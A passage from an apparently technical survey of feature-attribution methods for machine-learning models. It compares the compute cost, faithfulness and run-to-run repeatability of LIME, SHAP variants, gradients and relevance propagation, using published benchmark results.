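| Erasing one feature at a time | $p+1$ | 0 | 56 hours |
| Integrated gradients with $m$ steps | $m$ | $m$ | 83 hours ($m=100$) |
| LIME, KernelSHAP or RISE with $n$ masks | $n$ | 0 | 35 days ($n=3{,}000$) |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^p$ | 0 | 33 years if the reviews had only 20 words |

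The gradient takes little compute because a single backward pass returns the derivatives for all 200 words. LIME users can choose any number of masks, but without a penalty the linear fit needs at least $p+1$ different versions of the review to determine $p$ scores and a constant.

Graphics processors can run many inputs at once, which shortens every method's running time. If the developer can run 50 inputs in the time of one, LIME takes 17 hours and the gradient takes one minute, so LIME still takes 1,000 times as long. The 3,000 masked versions of a review don't depend on one another, so a company with enough processors could run them all simultaneously and return the map almost immediately, though it would still pay for 3,000 passes.

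Language models add another multiplier because they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compute scores at every generation step. A separate map for each token of a 500-token answer would multiply every row of the table by 500.

Pass counts can also be a poor guide to running time. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, timed several methods on a video classifier. MambaLRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, but its published code took 19.8 seconds per map. After they rewrote the code to use faster low-level routines, the same two passes took 0.14 seconds, which is about 140 times faster.

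### When exact Shapley values are feasible

The Shapley formula covers every subset of the features. An algorithm might not have to, but for some models there is probably no fast way to compute the values exactly. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for logistic regression, even when the features are statistically independent. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and the running time of every known method for doing that grows exponentially with the size of the formula in the worst case.

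How hard it is to compute Shapley values for logistic regression depends on which output the developer explains. The model adds up weighted features to get the log-odds, then converts these into a probability. The hardness result applies to the probability. For the log-odds with independent features, each Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

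Hardness results also describe the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that NP-hard problems are not necessarily intractable in practice, and that solvers for one important class have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. This helps only partly with Shapley values, because those solvers look for one best solution, whereas Shapley values require a sum over all subsets. Computer scientists generally believe that such counting problems are harder.

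Decision trees are the main exception. A tree with 64 leaves can return at most 64 different outputs, and whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the tests along one branch. TreeSHAP goes down each tree and tracks all the subsets of features together. Its running time grows with $T L D^2$, for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$. With 500 trees, 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 1.2 million small steps. For a table with 50 columns, enumerating the subsets would take about $10^{15}$ evaluations of the whole model.

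TreeSHAP is exact in that it has no sampling error, but its scores still depend on how it fills in missing features. When a split uses a missing feature, the original version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went down it.

### Whether more computation gives more faithfulness

A developer can use more computation by running the same method with more samples or steps, or by switching to a method that needs more passes. The distinction matters because more samples or steps only bring a map closer to the one the same method would produce with unlimited computation, and that map may itself be unfaithful.

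Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, measured how quickly a variant of integrated gradients converges when it follows a learned path from the baseline to the input instead of a straight line. The scores should sum to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input. On small photographs of birds, the sum was off by 19.3% with 10 steps, 5.3% with 50 and 1.3% with 200, so doubling the steps roughly halved the error. But scores can sum correctly and still be misleading, as when a black baseline gives every pixel of a black ball a score of zero.

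To find out whether computation buys faithfulness, we need a model for which the correct answer is known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, built such models by planting a shortcut in the training data:

1. They took a dataset of labelled texts and copied some of the texts at random.
2. They inserted artificial tokens that occur nowhere else in the dataset into the copies, and set the labels by a rule about these tokens. The modified dataset was 20% larger than the original.
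3. They trained one model on the modified data and another on the original data.
4. They tested both on texts whose labels all followed the rule. The first model had to score close to 100% and the second no better than chance, which shows that the first relies on the planted tokens and that nothing else in the texts gives the label away.
5. They checked whether each saliency method put the planted tokens at the top of its ranking.

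There were three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the "token in context" shortcut, that token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the "ordered pair" shortcut, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label. For the two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single special tokens into the ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a model could not infer the label from one token alone.

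They planted each of the three shortcuts in three datasets: SST2 (film reviews of about 20 tokens), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and a collection of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. They trained both BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older kind of network that processes text word by word). Every model with a planted shortcut scored at least 99.7% on the rule-based texts, while the models trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

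The table gives BERT's precision, the share of the planted tokens that appear in the top one or two places. The gradient score is the L2 norm of the gradient vector. The integrated gradients column shows the setting with the best overall results, which used a mask token as its baseline and gave the same precision with 100 steps as with 1,000.

| Dataset and shortcut | Gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME, 100 samples | LIME, 1,000 | LIME, 3,000 |
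|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
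| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Increasing LIME's samples from 100 to 1,000 raised its average precision by 0.14 and would add ten days to the audit of 100,000 reviews. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 raised it by only 0.01 and would add another 23 days. For integrated gradients, ten times as many steps made a visible difference only when the developer explained BERT's probability instead of its raw score, and then mostly for the token-in-context shortcut (from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST2, for example).

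The gradient matched or beat the methods that needed more computation in every row except one, where LIME with 3,000 samples scored 1.00 and the gradient 0.99. Some choices that required no extra computation affected the results more than adding computation did. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the components of the gradient vector instead of taking its length, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46, perhaps because positive and negative components cancel. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients scored the same as gradient times input, so its extra steps did not improve the score.

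On the LSTM, by contrast, the length of the gradient averaged only 0.61 over the nine combinations, against 0.82 for gradient times input, 0.85 for LIME with 3,000 samples and 0.88 for integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged. A developer who had concluded from BERT that the gradient is enough would have missed about half of the planted tokens in most of the LSTMs.

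These results come from one trained copy of each model and a single run. The test also covers only the top of the ranking, for shortcuts that involve one or two artificial tokens, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the scores are accurate. It does refute the general claim that maps that take more computation are more faithful.

### Large language models

BERT is tiny by current standards and classifies text instead of writing it. For larger models, the evidence is more mixed. Huang and Chan compared several methods on a Llama model with eight billion parameters and a Mistral model with seven billion. The methods ranged from the plain gradient to value zeroing, which needs many forward passes because it blanks out one token's internal representation at a time.

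Huang and Chan also found a flaw in an existing faithfulness test for such models. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its saliency score, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text and looks more faithful. They rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. After this correction, no method dominated on sufficiency, so value zeroing's many passes didn't give it a clear lead there. Their own method, which combines gradients with attention and needs no extra forward passes, did well on comprehensiveness.

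*Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (2024) reports evidence to the contrary. On Vicuna, an open language model, Shapley value sampling gave the more faithful and more plausible explanations. This method adds the words in random orders and averages the changes in output. The computation was so demanding that the comparison was limited to 100 test inputs per dataset, which weakens the evidence about whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

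*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also reports gains from extra computation. The method uses second derivatives, which describe how the effect of one token changes with another, and it outperformed the other methods in the paper's comparison. The paper then reduces the computation by approximating the second derivatives and splitting texts of 2,048 tokens into overlapping windows of 512. These changes preserved most of the method's faithfulness, though it remained slower than plain gradients on very long texts. Windows presumably work less well when a question at the end of a prompt depends on a sentence near the beginning, because the two never share a window.

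*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the more radical view that neither kind of method computes faithful scores. It sets two conditions for faithfulness: the scores must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs like those the intervention produces. On this account, gradients fail the first condition because they describe the effect of tiny changes, while people want to know the effect of removing whole words. Perturbation methods fail the second because text with parts missing is unlike anything in the training data.

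If this is right, a thousand more samples won't help, and the computation is better used to train the model with masked texts than to explain its outputs. The argument seems strongest where users need the scores to predict changes in the output. A method only needs to rank tokens correctly to find the most important ones, and the gradient did so for BERT nearly every time without predicting the effect of removing any of them.

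### Buying a higher score

Results on image models are another reason to doubt that methods requiring more computation are more faithful. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared many methods on two tests. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image, most salient first, and averages the model's confidence, so higher is better. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, so lower is better.

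On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, integrated gradients had a better deletion score than the plain gradient (0.065 against 0.125) but a worse insertion score (0.154 against 0.257). The same pattern appeared in all four combinations of model and dataset. Whether the additional steps improve or reduce faithfulness therefore depends on the test. RISE took 6.3 seconds per map, and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the best mask of a given size, took 33.5 seconds. Grad-CAM, a gradient method that needs only one forward and one backward pass, scored higher than both on insertion for ResNet50 (0.563 against 0.480 and 0.516), while RISE did slightly better on deletion.

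Zhang and McMillan then optimised for the score directly, adjusting masks of five sizes for 100 rounds each so that the visible part of the image would make the model as confident as possible. This raised the insertion score on ResNet50 to 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best standard method. As the test is usually interpreted, these maps were the most faithful.

The optimised maps probably show patterns that trigger the model rather than the evidence it used for its original prediction. For each image, Zhang and McMillan switched off the internal channels that had supported that prediction. The other methods then kept 38% to 46% of their insertion scores, but the optimised maps kept 82%, so most of their score came from parts of the network that the original prediction hadn't needed. The optimiser could even make ResNet50 recognise a requested object in an entirely black image 97% of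 the time.

When Zhang and McMillan blocked changes that moved the internal activations away from their original values, the insertion score fell to 0.590 and the share that survived to 42%. At 1.6 seconds per map, that still beats the standard methods on insertion, so some of the extra computation may have been useful. They caution that their checks can rank methods but can't certify one, and that the results depend on which channels they switch off and how.

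### Cheaper maps and what they lose

The most obvious way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples. For LIME on BERT, going from 1,000 samples to 100 cut the number of passes by 90% and lowered precision by 0.14. With fewer samples, the scores also vary more from run to run. Precision fell more for longer texts and more complex shortcuts, dropping from 0.70 to 0.44 on IMDB with an ordered pair.

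Grouping features also reduces computation. A 200-word review may have ten sentences, and exact Shapley values for ten features need 1,024 evaluations instead of $2^{200}$. The audit would then take 12 days, while erasing one sentence at a time would take three hours. But grouping loses detail. If we treat "Never dull" as a single feature, it scores 0.4, and readers can't tell from that score that "dull" alone would lower the output.

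Developers can also train a second model, an explainer, to predict the scores. FastSHAP does this without ever computing an exact Shapley value:

1. It draws an input $x$ from the training data and a random subset $S$ of its features.
2. The explainer returns a score $\phi_i(x)$ for every feature.
3. The original model gives its output $v_x(S)$ with only the features in $S$ known, and its output $v_x(\varnothing)$ with none known.
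4. Training adjusts the explainer to reduce the squared error

$$\Bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2$$

This is the KernelSHAP fit, but for all inputs together. A perfectly trained explainer would return the Shapley values if the subsets came from the right distribution and the scores summed to the correct total. Each new map then takes one forward pass through the explainer. Stochastic amortization is a simpler variant that computes rough Shapley estimates with few samples and trains the explainer to predict them. Random errors in the estimates tend to cancel out over many inputs, but the explainer will learn any systematic error.

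Training an explainer saves time only if the developer needs enough maps. Suppose training takes 24 hours and each map then takes 10 milliseconds. The explainer becomes faster overall than LIME, at 30 seconds per map, after about 2,900 maps, and faster than a gradient, at 30 milliseconds per map, after about 4.3 million. The count restarts whenever the original model changes, because the explainer must be retrained. An explainer is also likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to understand.

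For long prompts, SPEX relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few words and combinations of words matter. It treats the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each combination, with nearly all of them close to zero. It chooses the masks so that each large term leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs, much as an error-correcting code reveals which bits of a message are wrong. ProxySPEX instead fits decision trees to the outputs for random masks and extracts the important combinations from the trees. Both can recover interactions, which scores for individual words can't represent. But if the output depends a little on everything, the sparsity assumption fails and the recovered terms may be wrong.

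Relevance propagation requires access to the model's internals but takes even less computation, about as much as computing one gradient. It starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of the last layer in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the words or pixels. Each new kind of layer needs its own rules, and AttnLRP adds rules for the attention layers of transformers.

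In the tests by Zhang and McMillan on a vision transformer, AttnLRP had by far the best deletion score (0.061, with the next best at 0.165), but its insertion score of 0.518 was only average. Trędowicz and colleagues give a more complete picture of cost and faithfulness for their video classifier, which needs 37 milliseconds and 0.51 gigabytes for a prediction:

| Method | Forward and backward passes | Extra time (ms) | Extra memory (GB) | Faithfulness (high is good) |
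|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 1 and 1 | 194 | 5.67 | 0.258 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 16 and 16 | 2,017 | 5.47 | 0.245 |
| MambaLRP, rewritten | 1 and 1 | 143 | 7.01 | 0.547 |
| READ | 1 and 0 | 125 | 3.47 | 0.452 |
| READ, layer by layer | 1 and 0 | 172 | 0.06 | 0.452 |

Layer-CAM combines a layer's activations with their gradients, and MambaLRP is a form of relevance propagation. This type of classifier condenses the video into a running summary, and READ, the paper's own method, splits that summary into the contributions of individual patches without a backward pass. The faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, measured on a smaller version of the classifier and a dataset of human actions.

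Integrated gradients took 14 times as long as relevance propagation and was less than half as faithful. It also did worse than relevance propagation on the other two datasets, and when the test ranked only frames or only regions of the picture. It used only sixteen steps, so more might have helped. The trade-off between relevance propagation and READ is mainly in memory. Methods with a backward pass have to store the activations of every layer, whereas READ can discard each layer's data before moving to the next. READ produces an identical map and reduces the extra memory from 3.47 to 0.06 gigabytes, but takes 47 milliseconds longer. The text of the paper gives shorter times than its table (88 milliseconds for READ instead of 125, for example), so the order of the methods is more reliable than the exact figures.

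### Cheap and applicable to any model

Relevance propagation and gradients are no use to someone who can't see inside the model. Boggust and colleagues interviewed a computational biologist who uses proprietary models through a web page that accepts data and returns predictions. According to MIT News' *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models*, the researchers found no method that was both computationally efficient and applicable to any model. Boggust wondered whether the two aims might be "theoretically in conflict with one another".

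Computing a single saliency map of an arbitrary model takes longer with queries alone than with access to the model's internals. The simplest case is a linear model with $p$ weights and a constant. Someone who can only query it must find $p+1$ unknowns and learns one number per query, so they need $p+1$ queries. With access to the internals, one forward and one backward pass return all the weights. For a 200-word review and the times above, that is 2 seconds against 30 milliseconds, and models with interactions need even more queries. No algorithm can close this gap without knowing something about the model in advance.

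The methods that need less computation all get around this limit by adding an assumption or moving the computation elsewhere. SPEX assumes that few terms matter, so it needs fewer queries. FastSHAP works with any model that can be queried and produces each map with little computation, but it must first be trained on a large number of queries to that particular model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reduces computation by scoring whole sentences and using a surrogate model in place of the language model. A map from a surrogate may be faithful to the surrogate but not to the original model, and for open-ended answers there is no correct map to check it against.

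So the gap that Boggust and colleagues found has narrowed for users who need many maps of one stable model. The biologist may not be one of them, because training an explainer through a web page could take more queries than the page allows, and the owner could replace the model without notice.

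## Repeatability: whether the same input gets the same explanation twice

A saliency method is repeatable if it returns the same map on every run for the same model, input, target and settings, such as the number of samples. The random seed (the number from which a program generates its random draws) may change between runs, because nothing about the model makes one seed better than another. A biologist who can only query a model will probably use LIME, KernelSHAP or another method that draws random samples, so two runs on the same protein can give different maps.

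The target is the output that the map explains. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and maps of different answers should differ. A repeatability test on a language model therefore has to use the same answer each time.

### Where the variation comes from

Random masks are the most common source of differences between runs. For "Never dull", KernelSHAP can draw only two masks besides the full and empty reviews. One keeps "never" and gives an output of 0.4, and the other keeps "dull" and gives 0.1. If a run draws only the first mask, "never" scores −0.1, because keeping it lowers the output from the empty review's 0.5 to 0.4. The two scores must sum to 0.4, the full review's output minus the empty review's, so "dull" scores 0.5. If the run draws only the second mask, "dull" scores −0.4 and "never" scores 0.8. The same review therefore gets (−0.1, 0.5) on about half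 of the runs and (0.8, −0.4) on the rest.

Integrated gradients returns the same map every time with a black baseline, but Boggust and colleagues point out that it also becomes non-deterministic with a baseline of random noise. SmoothGrad instead adds noise to copies of the input and averages their maps. With 50 copies, the average still varies somewhat between runs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the average converges to a fixed map as the number of copies grows, provided that the gradients are bounded.

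Even a plain gradient can vary slightly between runs because of the hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $10^{16} + 1 - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $10^{16} - 10^{16} + 1$ gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and don't always add them in the same order. The differences are usually far too small to see in a heatmap, though they can swap the ranking of two features whose scores nearly tie. Developers can often force a fixed order, but this makes the computation somewhat slower.

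### How to measure it

Many users only read the top of a saliency map, so a common measure is top-$k$ overlap. The developer runs the method twice and compares the sets $A$ and $B$ of the $k$ highest-ranked features. Some papers report the shared fraction $|A \cap B|/k$, and others the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two runs share four of their top five features, the shared fraction is 0.8 and the Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67. Neither number changes if the top five are reordered. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) therefore calculates the Jaccard index separately for the top feature, the top two, and so on up to five.

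Rank correlation covers the whole ranking. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{p\,(p^2-1)}$$

for $p$ features, where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two runs. With five features, swapping the top two gives 0.9, and so does swapping the bottom two. In a 200-word review, swapping the top two words leaves the correlation above 0.99999, although it changes the answer to the question of which word mattered most.

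Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) use two indices, both from 0 to 100, in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures how consistently LIME chooses the same features. It is the average fraction of features shared by two runs, taken over all pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how consistent the chosen features' scores are. For each feature, they take a 95% confidence interval for its score from every run that selected it and count the pairs of intervals that overlap, then average the result over features.

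A high CSI doesn't show that the scores are precise, because a run with few samples has wide intervals, and wide intervals overlap easily. If the intervals are accurate and the runs independent, two intervals for the same coefficient overlap about 99.4% of the time, whether each run used 100 samples or 100,000. A low CSI suggests that something beyond ordinary sampling noise is changing the coefficients, such as a different selection of features in each run.

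### How many samples a ranking needs

Suppose a method scores each feature by averaging $n$ random samples. With unlimited samples, one feature would score 0.30 and another 0.25. The noise in each sample has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent between the two features. We can work out how often two runs will put the features in different orders:

1. The average of $n$ samples has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$.
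2. The difference between the two averages has a mean of 0.05. Its variance is $1/n + 1/n$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/n}$.
3. For large $n$ the difference is approximately normal. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal cumulative distribution, one run gets the order right with probability

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{2/n}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(0.05\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

4. Two runs disagree when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability $2p(1-p)$.

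| Samples per run | Standard error of each score | One run gets the order right | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 64% | 46% |
| 400 | 0.050 | 76% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 87% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 99.98% | 0.04% |

Halving the error from 0.100 to 0.050 takes four times the samples, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, $n$. Similarly, two features whose true scores are 0.025 apart need four times as many samples to be ranked as consistently as two whose scores are 0.05 apart. If the true scores are equal, two runs disagree about the order half the time, however many samples they use.

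The independence assumption isn't exactly right for LIME and KernelSHAP, because they use the same samples for every feature. If the errors of the two features had a correlation of 0.5, half as many samples would be enough. But KernelSHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total, so an error that raises one score has to lower others, which tends to increase the number of samples needed.

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) and *GLIME* (2023) each derive a number of samples that is enough to bring LIME's scores within a distance $\epsilon$ of their limit. Both numbers grow with $\epsilon^{-2}$, so halving the distance takes four times as many samples. Both also contain the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the width of LIME's weighting kernel. Narrowing the kernel from 1 to 0.5 multiplies this factor by about 163,000. These numbers are upper bounds and probably far above what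 LIME needs in practice. But a narrower kernel should still require more samples, because it gives most of the random versions of the image almost no weight and the fit then depends on the few that remain.

### How much LIME and SHAP vary in practice

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest of 500 decision trees to tell benign from malignant breast tumours, using 30 measurements per tumour. They ran LIME 100 times on one test case, with 1,000 samples per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared in every explanation. They also tested a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables, which LIME treats as 600 features. For that many features, 1,000 samples is not much more than the 601 that a linear fit without a penalty would require.

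The table gives the average Jaccard index over 20 runs for one tumour and two hospital patients. S-LIME is meant to make explanations more repeatable by drawing more samples when the ranking is uncertain.

| Features compared | Tumour: LIME | Tumour: S-LIME | Patient 1: LIME | Patient 1: S-LIME | Patient 2: LIME | Patient 2: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
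| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

For the tumour, LIME always ranked the same two features highest, but their order differed in 39% of the pairs of runs. For the second patient, two runs typically shared only one or two of their top five features. A doctor who ran LIME only once could not have known that its explanations varied.

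Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, used 5,000 samples per run and still found large differences between runs. They trained a random forest and a small neural network on each of three medical datasets (breast cancer, liver disease and hepatitis), then ran LIME ten times on one randomly chosen test case. The average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) was 9% to 18% for the random forests and 39% to 58% for the neural networks. So a sample count that is enough for one model may be far too small for another trained on the same data.

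These experiments cover one or two inputs per model. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, explained 50 inputs from each of four tables (diabetes, heart disease, customer churn and mobile phones), with 50 runs per input. For each feature, they estimated the distribution $q_i$ of its scores across the runs. They then measured how well two features are separated by

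$$d(q_i,q_j) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(q_i,q_j)}{\int \max(q_i,q_j)}$$

which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if the features in its top $k$ are all separated by at least 0.9, and its stability level is the largest such $k$. In the example with scores of 0.30 and 0.25, $d$ would be 0.33 with 100 samples, 0.73 with 1,000 and 0.99 with 10,000. The threshold of 0.9 corresponds there to about 2,900 samples, at which two runs disagree 6% of the time.

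SHAP was usually more repeatable than LIME when both used the same number of samples. For random forests, its stability level was at least as high as LIME's on every input from the churn and diabetes tables, on 96% of inputs from the mobile table and on 74% from the heart table. On churn and diabetes, its scores hardly varied. The small size of the tables probably explains part of this lead. A table with eight columns has only 256 subsets, so a program can evaluate all of them instead of drawing masks at random. The advantage may shrink for a 200-word review, which has far more subsets.

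Repeatability can be checked with fewer than 50 runs. Conti and colleagues found that their estimates changed little with the number of runs, although with only five runs the features of the mobile table looked better separated than they were.

### Remedies and their price

A developer can draw more samples to make LIME's explanations more repeatable, and S-LIME automates the choice of how many. LIME usually builds its explanation by adding one feature at a time. At each step, S-LIME tests whether the two leading candidates would probably keep the same order in another run. If they might not, the algorithm calculates how many samples it needs and starts again.

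Suppose the observed gap is 0.05 after 1,000 samples with the noise of the earlier example. A second run would have its own noise, so the difference between the gaps in the two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 2/1000}$, or 0.063. For 95% confidence, the gap has to be at least 1.645 times as large, which is 0.104. It is only 0.79 times as large, so S-LIME asks for

$$n' = 1000 \times \left(\frac{1.645}{0.79}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}330$$

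samples. Near-ties would keep the algorithm running almost forever, so Zhou and colleagues set a cap of 10,000 samples for the tumour and 100,000 for the hospital patients. The good results in the table could therefore take up to 100 times as many model evaluations as ordinary LIME. The remaining disagreement about the tumour came from two features with almost the same local effect.

DLIME removes the random draws. It clusters the training data and fits the linear model to the examples in the cluster nearest to the input. Zafar and Khan report a Jaccard distance of zero in every test, as they would for any method without a random step. But DLIME needs the training examples, which the biologist doesn't have, and it replaces LIME's thousands of samples near the input with however many examples the cluster contains. Zafar and Khan split each of their three datasets into just two clusters. The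 hepatitis data covered 80 patients, 64 of them for training, so the linear model had at most 63 to learn from, and some may have been quite unlike the patient in question. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that small datasets could make the local fit less accurate, but they measured only stability, not how much accuracy DLIME gives up.

Paired sampling improves KernelSHAP without changing what it estimates. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) suggest following each random mask with its complement, which keeps exactly the features the first mask removed. For "Never dull", the pair always consists of "never" alone and "dull" alone, and the fit returns the exact Shapley values of 0.35 and 0.05 on every run. Two independent masks would be identical half the time, and the fit would then return one of the two wrong maps.

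With more features, pairing reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Covert and Lee prove that, under a condition on the model, paired masks give more precise scores than the same number of independent masks. They prove this for a variant of KernelSHAP that is easier to analyse, and they found a similar improvement in the original. *Shapley Values* (2025) adds a proof that pairing helps KernelSHAP itself, and an example in which 256 samples give very accurate estimates on average. Pairing needs no extra evaluations for a given number of masks, so there is little reason not to use it.

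Control variates reduce the noise by correcting for a known error. The developer chooses a simpler model whose Shapley values are easy to calculate exactly, and estimates the values of both models from the same random samples. If the estimate for the simple model comes out too high, the estimate for the real model is probably too high as well, so the developer subtracts part of the error:

$$\hat{\phi}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\phi} - c\,\bigl(\hat{\phi}_{\text{simple}} - \phi_{\text{simple}}\bigr)$$

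With the best choice of $c$, the variance is multiplied by $1-r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two estimates. At $r = 0.9$, this reduces the variance about as much as taking five times as many samples. In the earlier example, it would reduce the disagreement at 1,000 samples from 23% to 1%. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) reports large reductions on several datasets with almost no extra computation. The gain depends on how closely the simple model approximates the real one, so it should be smallest for models that behave erratically near the input.

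Other remedies report the variation without removing it. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP fit the linear model by Bayesian regression, which gives each score a range of plausible values. With 1,000 samples, the two features in the example might have 95% intervals of 0.24 to 0.36 and 0.19 to 0.31. Because these intervals overlap, the reader should not rely on the order of the features. With 10,000 samples, the intervals would shrink to 0.28 to 0.32 and 0.23 to 0.27 and no longer overlap. Zhou and colleagues note that the Bayesian approach, unlike S-LIME, requires choosing a prior, the range of scores assumed before any samples are seen.

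Intervals for single scores don't directly show how much of a ranking is reliable. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) tests this with two procedures. One checks whether the top feature really beats all the others, then moves down the ranking until a test fails. The other checks only whether the right features are in the top $K$, in any order. A feature often comes first partly by luck, so the tests calculate their probabilities conditional on the observed winner. If the two features in the example were the only ones and their observed scores matched the true ones, the p-value would be 0.72 with 100 samples, 0.26 with 1,000 and 0.0004 with 10,000.

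A developer can't keep sampling until such a test succeeds, because repeating the test makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore propose SPRT-SHAP, which uses a test designed for continuous checking. They also propose StableSHAP, which calculates how many more samples the uncertain pairs of features need. The tests assume that the errors of different features are independent. This holds when each feature has its own samples, but KernelSHAP uses the same samples for all of them. In Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments, the tests remained valid anyway and were, if anything, too cautious.

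A significant result means that more samples would probably not change the ranking, though the ranking may still be unfaithful.

### Whether a repeatable map is a better one

Zhou and colleagues call repeatability the most important property of any explanation technique, because explanations that change from run to run give users little insight into the model. To see how far this is right, we can split a method's error into two parts. Let $\hat{\phi}$ be the map from one run and $\phi$ the map that the user wants. Then

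$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\phi}-\phi\|^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\phi}-\mathbb{E}[\hat{\phi}]\|^2}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat{\phi}]-\phi\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}$$

Repeatability concerns only the variance, which measures how far the maps from repeated runs scatter around their average. It does not cover bias, the distance from that average to the correct map.

The average squared difference between two independent runs on the same input is twice the variance, and the average squared error of a single run can't be smaller than the variance. So if runs differ widely, a single run can't be accurate on average, and we can conclude this without knowing the right map.

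The reverse doesn't hold, because a method can have no variance and still have a large bias. A program could give the first word of every text a score of 1, the second 0.9 and so on, and it would return the same map on every run without using the model. Conti and colleagues point out that scores like these would achieve perfect $k$-stability. The edge detector is also perfectly repeatable and ignores the model. Visani and colleagues express a similar reservation about their indices, since LIME can give the same explanation on every run and still represent the model poorly.

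Fixing the random seed gives perfect repeatability with less computation. If KernelSHAP draws one mask for "Never dull" and the seed selects the mask that keeps "never", it will return (−0.1, 0.5) every time. Each score is still 0.45 away from its Shapley value. Comparing runs no longer reveals the variance, but the map is no more accurate than before.

Fixing and recording the seed lets an auditor reproduce a map exactly, but it also lets a lender choose a seed that gives the explanation it prefers. With 100 samples, a run puts the features with true scores of 0.30 and 0.25 in the wrong order 36% of the time. A lender that wanted to name the lower-scoring feature as the main reason for a refusal could try five seeds, with an 89% chance that at least one would give that order. The published map would then pass any check that reruns the program with the same seed, so auditors should try other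 seeds as well.

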